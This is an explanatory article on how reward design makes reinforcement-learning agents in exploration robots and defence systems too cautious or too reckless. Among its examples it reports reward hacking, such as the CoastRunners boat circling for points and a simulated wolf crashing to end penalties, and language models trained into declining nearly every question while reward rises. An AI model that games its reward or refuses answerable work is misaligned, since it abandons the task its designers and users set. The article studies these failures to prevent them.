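# Over-cautious and reckless reinforcement learning agents in exploration robots and defence systems

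## How rewards make a learned policy too cautious or too reckless

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program by trial and error. The program acts, receives a number that scores the result, and adjusts its behaviour to make higher scores more likely. Engineers use it when they can state what a machine should achieve but can't easily write down how, as is often true for a robot on rough ground or an aircraft manoeuvring against another. The program's early attempts go badly, so much of the training happens in simulators.

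The designers have to put everything they care about into a single score, the reward, and if they get it wrong, the program may learn a policy, or rule of behaviour, that is too cautious or too reckless. An over-cautious policy avoids actions the designers would have wanted, so the machine may turn back or hold fire when it should not. If it does little or nothing, such as standing still, the policy is also called passive. A reckless policy takes risks or does harm that the designers would not have accepted, such as crashing the machine or attacking the wrong target. Both errors come from fairly simple arithmetic, and in exploration robots and defence systems they can lead to failed missions, lost machines and deaths.

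### The arithmetic of standing still

A rover might be at the edge of a patch of loose sand, with a rock on the far side that scientists want to examine. The learning program that drives the rover is called the agent. At each time step, it observes the state of the world (position, slope, wheel slip) and chooses an action, such as driving forward or waiting. Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez (2024), in *Safe and Robust Reinforcement Learning*, define the policy as a mapping from states to the probabilities of actions. The reward function is a formula that gives each step a score, called the reward. An episode is one attempt, which ends when the rover arrives, crashes or runs out of time, and its return is the sum of its rewards. Over thousands of episodes, training shifts the policy towards actions that tend to lead to high returns.

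Suppose the rover receives a reward of 10 for reaching the rock, a penalty of C for crashing, and 0 for waiting. If it gets across with probability p, the expected reward for crossing is 10p − (1 − p)C. Crossing is therefore better than waiting, on average, only if C is below the break-even penalty of 10p/(1 − p).

| Chance of getting across | Break-even crash penalty |
|---|---|
| 95% | 190 |
| 80% | 40 |
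| 30% | about 4.3 |

A penalty that suits a skilled agent can stop a beginner from ever becoming skilled. Suppose the designers set the failure penalty C to 100. For an agent that succeeds 95% of the time, the expected reward for crossing is 9.5 − 5 = 4.5, so the rover crosses. Early in training, however, an agent might succeed only 30% of the time, which makes the expected reward 3 − 70 = −67. Training then pushes it towards waiting, and a rover that waits gets no practice on sand. Its success rate therefore stays near 30%, and at that rate waiting is the better choice.

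Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, applied the same kind of calculation to published reward functions for self-driving cars. They compared a trip that arrives, a trip that ends in a crash halfway, and a car that stays parked. Nine reward functions allowed the comparison, and under seven of them the crash scored higher than the parked car. The other two got that order right, but none of the nine demanded safer driving than that of a drunk 16- or 17-year-old American. Even under the strictest, a car could crash 2,000 times as often as such a driver and still score as well as one that never left its parking space. (One of the nine came from a racing video game, where real-world safety is beside the point.)

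The published rewards leaned heavily towards recklessness, perhaps partly because a heavy crash penalty can leave a learner stuck in "not moving". Knox and colleagues grant that this can happen, but reply that the definition of the task should not depend on how well the current policy drives. They suggest starting from a policy that can already drive, or beginning with a small collision penalty and raising it to its true value as the driving improves.

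A fixed penalty can also make an agent cautious at first and then willing to take risks. *BXRL* (2026) describes a simulated motorway driver whose reward function consisted mainly of a collision penalty and did not change during training. In the first million time steps, the agent learned to slow down and keep to the rightmost lane, and its survival score rose from 0.04 to 0.37. By four million steps, the score had reached 0.85. The agent then learned to speed up. It hit other vehicles more often, but the reward for speed outweighed the penalties.

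A similar break-even rule applies in training language models, where the passive option is to decline to answer. Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, studied a rule that gives a reward of 1 for a right answer, −λ for a wrong one and 0 for declining. An ideal agent answers whenever its chance of being right exceeds λ/(1 + λ). (In the same form, the rover's threshold is C/(C + 10), or 91% when C is 100.) Che and colleagues proved that gradual training can instead lead the model to decline nearly everything, provided that answering every question loses on average and that one shared confidence signal governs many questions. Losses on the hard questions then make the model less likely to answer easy ones too. In their experiments, within ten training steps, models stopped answering questions they could still solve.

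Meanwhile, the average reward rose towards zero because refusals were replacing losses, so the training curve appeared to show progress. The proof covers a simplified class of policies, and the experiments involved no robots. Still, a rover that learns from bad sand to refuse all sand would show the same pattern, including the rising average reward.

### Late rewards and early dangers

Most learning algorithms also use a discount factor, a number slightly below 1 that multiplies a reward once for every step before it arrives. Knox and colleagues note that for tasks with a definite end, the undiscounted total reward is generally the correct measure, and that researchers discount mainly because it helps learning. Discounting also changes how much risk the agent will take.

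Suppose the rock is 200 steps away, the risk of a crash at step 20 is 5%, and the crash penalty C is 50. Without discounting, the crossing is worth 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 50 = +7. With a discount factor of 0.99, a reward 200 steps away keeps only 13% of its value (0.99 to the power 200), so the expected reward of 9.5 shrinks to about 1.3. The expected loss of 2.5 shrinks only to about 2.0 because the crash would come much sooner. The crossing is now worth about −0.8, so the best policy is to wait. The break-even penalty has fallen from 190 to about 31. With a discount factor of 0.995, the crossing is worth roughly +1.2. A designer who chose C carefully but left the discount factor at a usual setting could get a passive rover and look for the fault in the wrong place.

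Discounting favours recklessness when the gain comes early and the penalty comes late. With a discount factor of 0.99, a crash penalty of 50 at step 200 counts for only 6.7 when the agent decides, so an immediate gain can outweigh a later crash. Lambert, Snoswell and colleagues (2022), in *Designing societally beneficial reinforcement learning systems*, observe that lab researchers commonly tune the agent's horizon, or how far ahead it looks, until they see the behaviour they want. They warn that in a real system this choice shifts harm onto whatever lies beyond the horizon.

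### When a crash is the cheapest way out

A time penalty meant to stop a rover from dawdling can make crashing its best option. Suppose the rover loses 0.1 points per step and 10 for a crash, earns 10 for finding the target, and has up to 300 steps per episode. If it cannot find the target, it loses 30 points by searching until time runs out, but only 10 by driving off a ledge at once. An immediate crash therefore scores better whenever the rover would otherwise search for more than 100 steps without success. It can score better even for a fairly competent rover. If successful searches take 150 steps, the rover must find the target more than 80% of the time for searching to score better than crashing immediately.

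The newsletter ChinAI's *The AI Wolf Refuses to Play the Game* translates a Chinese account of a game in which a simulated wolf earned 10 points for catching a sheep, lost 1 for hitting a rock and lost 0.1 for every second of delay. After 20,000 rounds of training, the designers found that the wolves were getting worse at hunting. The wolves had learned to run into the rock, because ten seconds of failed chasing lost them as many points as the collision, and early in training most chases failed.

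A robot-arm experiment gives weaker evidence of the same effect. In *Positive Safety Margins from Artificial Potential Field Reward Augmentation* (2026), the arm had to reach a goal among pillars, and its reward subtracted a constant penalty per step and the remaining distance to the goal. In preliminary runs a collision ended the episode, and the policy without an added safety term collapsed to a 100% collision rate. The researchers then let the arm pass through pillars for a penalty. They treat the collapse as a failure to learn and did not isolate its cause, but one would expect this result when nearly every step loses points and a collision stops the losses.

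*Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2016) proves a theorem about an idealised agent that knows its environment perfectly and for which the end of existence counts as zero. If all rewards are negative, the agent seeks the quickest certain end available. If they are zero or positive, it avoids actions that lead to certain death. Adding the same constant to every reward can therefore reverse its behaviour. For the rover, a small penalty per step favours ending the episode, even by crashing, while a small bonus per step favours prolonging it. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) also notes that bonuses repeated at every step can favour longer episodes or delayed endings over finishing the task.

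### High scores without the task

OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes the best-known example of a bonus displacing the task. OpenAI trained an agent on CoastRunners, a boat-racing game in which players are meant to finish the course quickly, preferably ahead of the others. The game gives points for hitting targets along the route but none directly for progress, and the researchers had assumed that the score would reflect how well the agent raced. The agent instead found an isolated lagoon where it could circle and repeatedly knock over three targets, timing its turns to hit them as they reappeared. Its boat caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way along the track, but on average it scored about 20% more than human players.

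Researchers call this reward hacking, which means scoring highly on the written reward without doing what the designers wanted. It can look placid as well as wild, as it did with the CoastRunners boat. The textbook section *Social Impact* gives the hypothetical example of a delivery robot that must have no unfulfilled tasks and hides so that nobody can give it any. In *Sight Over Site* (2025), an inspection robot earned a reward for facing its target. During training it often rotated in place until time ran out, collecting that reward as it came into line with the target, even though running out of time was penalised as heavily as a collision. The researchers added a penalty for staying within a small area for more than three consecutive steps.

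Other reward designs encourage movement directly. In *Nonholonomic Narrow Dead-End Escape with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a study of a car-like robot backing out of tight spaces, the reward gives 500 for escaping and subtracts 100 for a collision and 500 for a crash. It also adds small amounts for speed and turning, to discourage freezing. Because these small rewards also encourage pointless motion, the design depends on the large rewards staying much larger than the total the robot can collect by moving pointlessly.

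### Shaping that leaves the best policy alone

Designers add these extra terms because the plain reward is often too rare to learn from. A sparse reward scores only a few outcomes, such as reaching the rock. An untrained rover moving at random may never get there, and if every episode returns zero, the agent can't tell which actions were better. A dense reward scores many intermediate states and actions, such as distance covered, tilt and energy used. Adding intermediate rewards or penalties to speed up learning or steer behaviour is called reward shaping, and the difficulty is adding them without changing what the agent ends up doing.

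A reward added to guide an agent towards a goal can teach it the wrong behaviour. In 1998 Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm rewarded a simulated cyclist for riding towards a goal but did not penalise it for riding away. It rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016) illustrates the problem with a simple example. Each step carries a penalty of 1, reaching the goal earns 100, and the designer adds 3 for each step in the right direction. A step forward then earns a net reward of 2 and a step back loses 1, so the agent gains 1 each time it goes forward and back, and it can repeat this indefinitely.

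The repair comes from Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*. Give every state s a number Φ(s), its potential, which might measure how close the state is to the goal. Whenever the agent moves from s to the next state s′, add

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the discount factor. In Klassen's example, with γ = 1 and a potential that rises by 3 from each position to the next, a step forward still gains 3 but a step back now loses 3. The round trip costs 2, as it did before anyone added a hint.

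The cancellation holds for any route. Each step adds the potential of the state the agent enters, and the next step subtracts it. In the discounted sum over an episode of T steps, all the intermediate potentials therefore cancel, leaving γᵀΦ(final state) − Φ(first state). If designers set the potential to zero wherever an episode can end, only −Φ(first state) remains. This term is the same whether the rover crosses, waits until the episode ends or drives off a ledge, so it cannot change which option is best.

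Unlike potential-based shaping, an ordinary penalty is not cancelled later in the route. If the rover loses 0.2 for each step on steep ground, a route with 60 steep steps loses 12, which is more than the reward for the rock. The best policy is then to stay put, although the designer never chose that trade-off. If the designer instead gave steep ground a potential of −5, the rover would (with γ = 1) lose 5 on entering the slope and regain 5 on leaving it. Ng and colleagues also proved that, without more knowledge of the task, a designer can't be sure that any other form of added reward will leave the best policy unchanged. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* notes that most successful robot learning has nonetheless relied on simpler shaping without this guarantee.

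The guarantee covers only the best policy for the reward the designers wrote, so if their C makes waiting the best policy, potential-based shaping will preserve the waiting. It also applies only to the policy at the end of learning, not to what happens during learning. *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance* (Khabibullaev and Dandekar, 2026) tested this on small grid worlds, including one where the agent had to find the single gap in a line of lava. In 20 runs across two tasks, agents got an ordinary bonus for moving closer to the goal, with no penalty for moving away. None of the 20 agents learned its task. They went round in loops because stepping back and forth between two squares was worth up to about 2.0, against at most 1 for reaching the goal.

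With potential-based shaping, most agents did learn, but they died more often early in training. When the potential was straight-line distance to the goal, 53% of episodes in the first 500,000 steps ended in lava, against 23% with no shaping. The potential is negative everywhere except at the end of an episode, where it must be zero. Lava ends the episode, so stepping into it brings an immediate reward. Halfway to the goal, that reward is +0.5, while the best step forward brings about +0.12. The shaping rewards add up to the same total over a whole episode however it ends, but an agent early in training reacts to the immediate reward. A potential that measured the walking distance around the lava gave faster learning than no shaping and a final success rate of 93% against 76%, though early deaths were still somewhat higher, at 29%. These deaths matter little in a simulator, but a team that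 trains on a physical robot has to pay for the damage.

### Counting only the worst cases

The option values so far have been averages, which can hide rare disasters. Designers may want to give those disasters more weight when a machine cannot be replaced. The usual tool is conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average result over the worst share of cases, such as the worst 5%. Suppose the rover makes 20 crossings with C = 50, of which 19 earn 10 and one ends in a crash. The average is +7. The worst 5% of cases is the crash alone, so CVaR at 5% is −50. The worst 10% is the crash and one success, which average −20. CVaR rises to 0, the value of waiting, only when the share reaches 30%, or six crossings out of 20. With any smaller share, an agent that maximises CVaR waits.

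The share of worst outcomes that CVaR averages therefore controls how cautious the policy is. *Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Bandit-Based Adaptation for Quadrupedal Locomotion* (2025), which applies CVaR to four-legged robots, notes that a share near 100% gives the ordinary average, while a share near zero is strongly risk-averse. At the lowest setting, only the single worst case counts. *RCSP* (2026), a study of robots moving among obstacles, explains why this is a bad idea when the robot plans by sampling possible futures. One freak sample can dominate the score and make the robot brake, hesitate, take long detours or never finish its route, even when most plausible futures are safe.

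Training for CVaR can also stall while the agent is still a beginner. *Efficient Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning* (Greenberg, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues, 2022) describes a maze in which the agent gains 16 points for reaching the target and loses 1 for each step, up to 32 steps. A short path leads past a spot where, one time in five, a guard takes an average of 32 points. A longer path avoids the guard. The short path has a better average return, but the long path has a better CVaR at 5%. The standard method for CVaR runs a batch of episodes and learns only from the worst 5%. In most training steps, the agent reached neither the guard nor the target in any of those episodes. They all returned −32, so the method had no differences to learn from. The agent took the safe long path in up to half of the episodes in a batch, but the method never used these because none were among the worst 5%.

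Greenberg and colleagues call this "blindness to success". Their remedy is to learn from all episodes at first and gradually narrow the focus to the worst ones, while sampling more of the difficult conditions. With both changes, the agent learned the long path. Knox and colleagues propose a similar remedy for crash penalties.

Caution does not guarantee protection from the worst outcomes. In *Mini-Batch Risk-Averse Deep Q-Learning* (2026), a rule-of-thumb threshold made a simulated underwater robot more conservative, but its average results became much worse and its bad outcomes were no milder. In two of three scenarios, its bad outcomes spread wider than those of a policy trained without risk aversion. Other methods handle danger separately from the reward. For example, constrained reinforcement learning caps a separately measured cost, and safety filters replace unsafe actions as they come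 up.

### Two kinds of loss, one of them easy to miss

In exploration, a reckless policy can end the mission suddenly. A collision may damage the robot's sensors or leave it stuck, and on another planet or under the sea there may be nobody to retrieve it. A passive policy fails more slowly, as the batteries, the season and the funding run out while the robot waits in front of ground it could cross, and the data are never collected. In defence, a reckless policy can lose an aircraft or attack friendly forces or civilians, while a passive one can fail to stop a missile. Whoever sets the firing threshold has to weigh the lives at risk from both kinds of error and express that judgement as a number.

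Inaction is much easier to overlook than a crash, because a test that counts only accidents gives a parked rover a perfect score. In the lava experiment, the agents that Khabibullaev and Dandekar trained with the ordinary progress bonus had by far the fewest early deaths of all the agents, about 8% of episodes, but they were also the ones that never learned to reach the goal.

Some recent evaluations of robots distinguish those that succeed safely from those that fail because they are too timid. *A Safe Action Is Not Enough* (2026) considers safety cost alongside task completion and episode length, since a low cost can mean that the robot took a safer path or that the episode stopped before it got anywhere. *ForesightSafety-VLA* (2026) classifies every episode as a safe success, unsafe success, safe failure or unsafe failure. Regulators of driverless cars have begun to ask for similar information.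 The rules set out in the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* require manufacturers to report incidents in which a vehicle became immobilised, as well as collisions.

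## Ground robots that stand still or refuse passable ground

A ground robot can stand still for two unrelated reasons. It may have learned during training that standing earns more reward than walking, so it stands still even on an empty floor. Or it may walk well, but its route planner classifies every path ahead as unsafe. A planner can fail this way even if engineers wrote all its rules by hand, without any learning.

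### How a legged robot learns to stand

A legged robot's controller usually receives a command, such as "forward at half a metre per second", and moves the joints to carry it out. In training, the reward rises when the robot matches the commanded speed and falls when it tilts, slips, jerks or strains its motors. Hwangbo, Lee and colleagues trained such a controller for ANYmal, a four-legged robot weighing about 32 kg, in *Learning Agile and Dynamic Motor Skills for Legged Robots* (2019). They report that low penalties on joint force and joint speed produce unnatural movements that may not work on a real machine, while high penalties make the robot stand still.

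They call standing a local minimum, meaning that small changes to the policy make it score worse, although a very different policy would score better. ANYmal's training also began there. The team's network set target positions for the joints, and an untrained network of that kind simply holds the robot up. (They preferred this to setting joint forces directly, which makes the robot fall over in many early attempts.)

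A common formula for the speed reward shows why the first steps are the hardest. In *Towards Embodiment Scaling Laws in Robot Locomotion* (2025), a study that trained controllers for many generated robot bodies, most robots earn 2 × exp(−e²/0.25) per time step, where e is the difference between the commanded and actual speeds.

| Commanded speed | Standing still | Shuffling at 0.1 m/s | Walking at the commanded speed |
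|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 m/s | 0.74 | 1.05 | 2.00 |
| 1.0 m/s | 0.04 | 0.08 | 2.00 |

At a commanded speed of 0.5 m/s, a standing robot already earns a reward of 0.74, so walking adds at most 1.26. If the penalties for walking exceed that, standing is the best policy, as waiting was for the rover with a high crash penalty. At 1 m/s, walking adds nearly 2 and is the best policy, but the robot may never find it. The shuffle it manages early in training adds only 0.04, which almost any penalty on movement outweighs.

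Hwangbo and colleagues solved the problem by raising the penalties gradually. They multiplied every penalty by a factor k, which started at 0.3 and was raised to the power 0.997 after each round of training. k reached about 0.41 after 100 rounds, 0.77 after 500 and 0.94 after 1,000. The speed term kept its full weight throughout, so the robot learned first to follow commands and then to follow them gently. The starting value has to be low enough to keep the robot from learning to stand still, and they say a designer can tune it by watching the first hundred rounds.

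On the real ANYmal, the finished policy had an average speed error of 0.143 m/s, against 0.231 m/s for the best existing controller, and a second policy raised the robot's speed record from 1.2 to 1.5 m/s. The paper is a reasonable historical source for the remedy in walking robots, but the general idea is older. Hwangbo and colleagues relate the remedy to curriculum learning, a 2009 proposal by Yoshua Bengio and colleagues to give a learner easier examples before harder ones, although the ANYmal team changed the objective instead of the examples.

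They also had to prevent falling from becoming the way to end a run with the smallest penalty, as crashing was for the rover with a time penalty. A penalty that grows without limit with the speed error can make falling the better option early in training, so they passed the error through a bell-shaped curve, which limits how much reward the robot can lose for bad tracking.

### Weights in recent controllers

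Raising penalties gradually is now common, and recent designs often start them at zero. *Towards Embodiment Scaling Laws in Robot Locomotion* raises them at a constant rate and reports that this makes training less sensitive to their exact values. Other teams tie the increase to the robot's progress. In *GeCCo* (2025), which trains legged robots to walk and handle objects, some penalties rise with a difficulty level that goes up only when the robot completes at least ten stages of its task in an episode. *Learning Sim-to-Real Humanoid Locomotion in 15 Minutes* (Seo, Sferrazza and colleagues, 2025) raises all its penalties as episodes get longer, which means the robot is falling less.

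Episode length alone is a risky measure, because a robot that stands still also lasts longer. To prevent stalling, *GeCCo* ends any episode in which the robot makes no progress for eight seconds. Seo and colleagues rely mainly on the speed reward to get the robot walking. They use fewer than ten reward terms, while humanoid controllers often have more than 20. They also command a speed of zero 20% of the time, so the robot learns to stand when it should.

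The weights vary widely. The table compares ANYmal's weights with those of three recent projects, including *Shape Your Body* (2026), which is about robot body design, and *Bridging the Gap* (2026), which covers the Unitree G1 humanoid.

| Controller | Weight on matching the commanded speed | Some of the penalty weights |
|---|---|---|
| Hwangbo and colleagues | 10 | foot slip 2.0, jerky joint force 0.5, tilt 0.4, joint speed 0.03 |
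| *Towards Embodiment Scaling Laws in Robot Locomotion* | 2.0 | tilt 5.0, vertical speed 2.0 |
| *Shape Your Body* | 2.0 | body height 30, joint posture 20, tilt 10, jerky actions 3.0 |
| *Bridging the Gap* (G1) | 1.0 | early end of the episode 200, rocking speed 0.05 |

These numbers can't be read as a ranking of caution, because each weight multiplies a different quantity. The weight of 30 on body height multiplies a squared error in metres, so a robot that sags by 5 cm loses only 0.075 per step. With a speed reward of 1.0 per step, the penalty of 200 equals the reward for 200 steps of perfect tracking, or four seconds at 50 decisions a second. *MPC-Injection* (2026) sets the same kind of penalty at 10 for a four-legged robot.

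*Shape Your Body* also replaces any negative total reward with zero, so a robot gains nothing by falling to avoid further penalties. But this doesn't give the robot more reason to walk than to stand, and the robot also receives a reward for staying alive.

*Motion Priors Reimagined* (2025) tested six weights between 0 and 100 for a penalty that discouraged a four-legged robot from departing from movements it had learned on flat ground. All six policies had high success rates on nearly flat terrain. With weights above 10, the robot coped less well with higher steps and steeper slopes, which a test on easy ground alone would not have shown. With weights below 0.001, it still succeeded often, but its gait no longer followed the learned movements.

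A penalty can also discourage movement indirectly. In *S2M-Trek* (2026), a wheel-legged robot carries loose balls on a plate, and the balls tend to shift when the robot speeds up or turns. The designers wanted to penalise ball movement without making the robot freeze, so they gave horizontal movement a weight of only 0.05. They gave vertical movement a weight of 0.25 because a bouncing ball is a better warning of trouble.

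### When standing passes for success

Walking tests usually count an episode as a success if it runs until time is up, because the robot has not fallen. Khandelwal and Gupta (2026) show in *Agent-Driven Autonomous Reinforcement Learning Research* that this can be misleading. They had Claude, Anthropic's AI model, run more than 70 training experiments on a simulated four-legged robot. Two types of policy had high survival rates, but one walked and the other stood still. The standing policy never advanced to harder terrain, and its speed error stayed above 1.4, compared with less than 0.3 for the walking policy. The paper says the two runs shared a reward configuration, but its results table lists default weights for the standing policy, so it's hard to tell how much the reward contributed.

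The project also shows how much a penalty's effect depends on the other reward terms. In one early run, weights of 10 on body height and tilt, together with a contact penalty of 0.1, produced a policy that made no progress and ended every episode with the robot's body on the ground. In a later run, the same two weights helped produce one of the best policies, which lasted the full time in 97.7% of episodes with a speed error of 0.266. By then the speed reward had a weight of 7 and the mix of gait rewards was different, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of either change. Raising the speed weight to 8 increased the total reward but made the speed error worse.

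### Obstacles the robot declines

A robot that has learned to walk may still refuse difficult ground. In *Light-Loco-Parkour*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a 90 cm humanoid to cross stepping stones and balance beams. Policies trained from scratch tended to stop in front of these obstacles to avoid falling, and the ordinary speed reward never corrected this. Designers often add a reward for getting closer to a goal position, but this robot had no way to track its overall position.

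The team instead added a bonus of 1.5 whenever the robot's forward speed was between 0.3 and 1.5 times the commanded speed. With the speed formula given earlier and a command of 1 m/s, a robot creeping forward at 0.3 m/s would receive a reward of only 0.28. The bonus raises this to 1.78, and a robot standing still doesn't get the bonus. Because the speed range is wide, the robot can slow down to climb without losing the bonus.

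Some robots avoid an obstacle by walking round it. *World-Model-Augmented Visual Locomotion for Humanoids on Foothold-Constrained Terrain* (2026) discourages such detours by adding a penalty for placing feet in zones just outside a staircase. It also adds a reward for stepping on successive stairs in order, which encourages climbing, because with the penalty alone the robot could still stop at the bottom.

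Dowdy, Reizian and Chagas Vaz (2026), in *Loco-Loco-RL*, saw similar caution on a physical robot. They gave the Robotis OP3, a small humanoid, a cheap depth sensor that measures 64 points on the ground ahead. On rough terrain, the robot often slowed down and stepped away from or avoided places that seemed likely to topple it, and it sometimes ignored the commanded speed. The researchers regard this as conservative safety behaviour that protects the hardware but limits where the robot can go.

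Their explanation is that the policy puts avoiding the end of an episode ahead of following the command. The published reward weights fit this, although they include no separate penalty for falling. At each step, the robot can earn up to 7 for matching the commanded speed, up to 5 for turning as commanded, and more for a regular gait, which has a weight of 10. A robot that falls loses all of these rewards for the rest of the episode, whereas one that ignores the speed command loses at most 7 per step. A robot can therefore learn to refuse passable ground even without a separate penalty for falling.

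### The freezing robot problem

Pete Trautman and Andreas Krause described a different kind of standstill, which they called the freezing robot problem, in *Unfreezing the Robot* (2010). To guide a robot through a crowd, a conventional planner predicts where each person will go and searches for a path that avoids everyone, but its predictions become less certain the further ahead it looks. Suppose it places each pedestrian within a circle whose radius is 0.2 m now and grows by 0.3 m every second. Four seconds ahead, each circle is 2.8 m wide, and two pedestrians are enough to block a 5 m corridor. Every path then looks unsafe, so the robot stops or makes pointless evasive moves.

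They argued that even perfect predictions of each individual would not be enough. In a dense crowd, there may be no gap wide enough for the robot if everyone else keeps to their path. People get through because others make room for them. A planner that treats pedestrians as moving obstacles, unaffected by what the robot does, rules out the possibility that they will make room for it.

They solved this by predicting the paths of the robot and the people together. The model starts with a range of likely paths for each of them, then lowers the probability of any combination in which two of them come too close. In the most probable combinations, everyone gives way a little, and the robot follows its path from one of these. In a later study, Trautman, Krause and two colleagues completed 488 runs with a real robot in a crowded cafeteria. At densities near one person per square metre, the cooperative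 planner performed about as well as human remote operators, while a planner without cooperation behaved unsafely more than three times as often as the cooperative one.

None of this used reinforcement learning. The remedy also creates a risk, since a robot that relies on people to step aside can hit someone who hasn't seen it.

Another approach is reinforcement learning, in which a policy can learn how pedestrians react by training among simulated ones. In *Crowd-Robot Interaction* (2019), Changan Chen and colleagues gave the robot a reward of 1 for reaching its goal, a penalty of 0.25 for a collision and a smaller penalty for passing too close. If we ignore discounting and the smaller penalty, trying to cross has a higher expected reward than waiting whenever the chance of success exceeds 20%, so these values encourage boldness. Tests of such policies commonly report successes and collisions,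 and the remaining runs are time-outs. A robot that freezes is recorded as a time-out in these tests, whereas a walking test would count it as having survived.

### A heavy penalty that did not prevent collisions

Andersson and Doherty (2019), in the ESANN conference paper *Deep RL for Autonomous Robots*, tested a much simpler navigation task. A simulated robot, which could move in any direction at up to 2 m/s, had to stay near the centre of a 3 m square while up to three round obstacles, each 1 m across, moved at up to 1 m/s. The robot lost points for its distance from the centre, plus 500 times the depth of any overlap with an obstacle, where 1 meant complete overlap. The researchers chose this penalty so that moving away from the centre should always be better than a significant collision, but they did not compare different penalties.

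Learning to handle moving obstacles took at least ten times as much experience as learning to handle fixed ones. After 40 million steps, the policies still had a hard collision (more than 20% overlap) about once every five to ten minutes. Longer runs of up to 120 million steps brought only small improvements. In a separate test, the researchers started the robot close to a bad position among the obstacles, and in four out of five cases training settled there, which means getting stuck when the obstacles are fixed.

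The same popular learning algorithm produced both collisions and a stuck robot on a task with very simple physics. Andersson and Doherty suspected that slow convergence and local minima were the cause. They expected safe policies to exist, because networks trained to imitate a safe controller had already handled harder versions of the problem. If they are right, a larger penalty would not have helped much, because the reward already favoured the right behaviour.

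### Caution that depends on novelty

A fixed penalty applies equally to ground a robot has crossed a thousand times and ground it has never seen. Mohammedalamen, Morrill and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Be Cautious*, tried to make an agent cautious only in unfamiliar situations, without telling it which actions were safe. They trained 2,000 neural networks to predict rewards from the same experience. The networks' predictions tend to be similar in familiar situations and to differ in new ones. The method repeatedly draws N of these predictions and improves the policy against the k worst. Setting k = 1 and N = 20 improves the policy against the most pessimistic of 20 predictions, while setting k equal to N uses the ordinary average.

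In the first task, the agent saw handwritten digits and earned 1 for naming one correctly and 0 for a mistake. It could also ask for help, which always earned 0.25. When then shown pictures of clothing, an ordinary agent, which trusts a single prediction of the rewards, asked for help less than 2% of the time. When the cautious method (1 of 20) planned for one picture at a time, it asked for help on 89% of the clothing pictures and 68% of pictures of letters. It asked on only 2% of new digits, so its caution did little to hold it back on familiar material. When it planned for all the clothing pictures together, it asked for help on only 29% of them.

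Asking for help became the preferred action because all the networks had learned, with enough experience, that it always gave the same reward. When the team added noise to the rewards and trained on only 1% of the digits, the networks did not learn that help was dependable, and the pessimistic method did not become more cautious.

A driving task was closer to robotics. The car earned 1 for each space it moved forward, lost 2 for each space in a ditch, and lost twice its current speed for hitting an obstacle. Obstacles appeared only in the ditches beside the road during training, but the researchers then placed them on the road. The ordinary policies almost always drove at full speed, while the more pessimistic ones drove slower, hit fewer obstacles and hit them at lower speeds. Some of the networks had generalised from collisions in the ditch to collisions on the road, and the pessimistic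 policies gave weight to those networks' predictions.

Mohammedalamen and colleagues deliberately defined no reward for the new situations and judged behaviour there qualitatively, so their results show that the agent became cautious but not whether it became too cautious. The method also assumes that the effects of the agent's actions are known and only the rewards are uncertain, but on unfamiliar sand the effects of a rover's actions are uncertain too.

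### Robots in tunnels and caves

DARPA, the US military's research agency, ran the Subterranean Challenge from 2018 to 2021. Teams scored points when their robots found objects such as backpacks and mannequins in tunnels, underground urban spaces and caves, so a robot that stayed safely at the entrance earned nothing. The team CERBERUS won the final with ANYmal robots. *Learning robust perceptive locomotion for quadrupedal robots in the wild* (2022), by Takahiro Miki and colleagues, describes the robots' walking controller.

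That controller did use reinforcement learning. The main difficulty was how far it should rely on the robot's map of the ground. Dust, water or vegetation can make a sensor report an obstacle that isn't there, or miss a hole that is. A robot that relies completely on its map may refuse harmless ground or step into a gap, while one that ignores the map has to find its footing by touch and walks more slowly. Miki and colleagues first trained a policy by reinforcement learning in a simulator with perfect information about the terrain. They then trained a second network to imitate that policy using unreliable maps and sensor readings from the robot's legs, so that it learned when to rely on each. In the final, four ANYmals covered more than 1,700 m without a fall.

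The learned controller controlled how the robots walked, while a separate program planned their routes. A robot that walked well could therefore still refuse passable ground if the route planner rejected it.

NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory led another team, CoSTAR, whose terrain planner used no reinforcement learning but also had to balance caution against progress. David Fan and colleagues described it in *STEP* (2021). The planner estimates the risk of crossing each patch of ground and how uncertain that estimate is. It then scores the patch by conditional value at risk (CVaR) and looks for a route with low total risk.

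Suppose engineers tighten the CVaR setting to a smaller share of the worst cases on a robot that can climb a 30 cm step. The robot's best estimate of the height of the step ahead is 15 cm. The uncertainty follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 6 cm when the robot is close and 12 cm when it is far away.

| Share of worst cases averaged | Step height used, close up | Step height used, from far away |
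|---|---|---|
| 90% | 16 cm | 17 cm |
| 50% | 20 cm | 25 cm |
| 5% | 27 cm | 40 cm |
| 1% | 31 cm | 47 cm |

At 50%, the robot accepts the step from any distance. At 5%, it would accept the same step from close up but rejects it from far away, and at 1% it rejects the step even when standing in front of it. In simulation, Fan and colleagues varied the setting from nearly the plain average to the worst 5% of cases. Looser settings typically gave shorter paths, and tighter ones gave statistically safer paths. They also ran the planner on wheeled and legged robots in an abandoned subway and a lava tube.

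A tighter setting may only force a detour in a wide cave, but it can leave no acceptable route in a narrow passage. At the 5% setting in the example, moving closer would show whether the robot can get through, but a planner that has already ruled out the passage won't send the robot closer to check.

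## Spacecraft controllers that learn behind a safety filter

A spacecraft controller, like a cave robot's planner, has to balance caution against progress, but nobody can go and free a stuck satellite. Most reinforcement learning for spacecraft has therefore stayed in simulators. *PINGU* (2026), which describes a ground-based robot that floats on air to imitate a spacecraft's motion, notes that tests on real hardware have covered a much narrower range of tasks than simulations have. In 2025, two teams flew learned controllers in orbit, one inside the International Space Station and one on a small satellite. Both teams had a simpler backup ready to take over if the learned policy went wrong.

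### A flying robot in the space station

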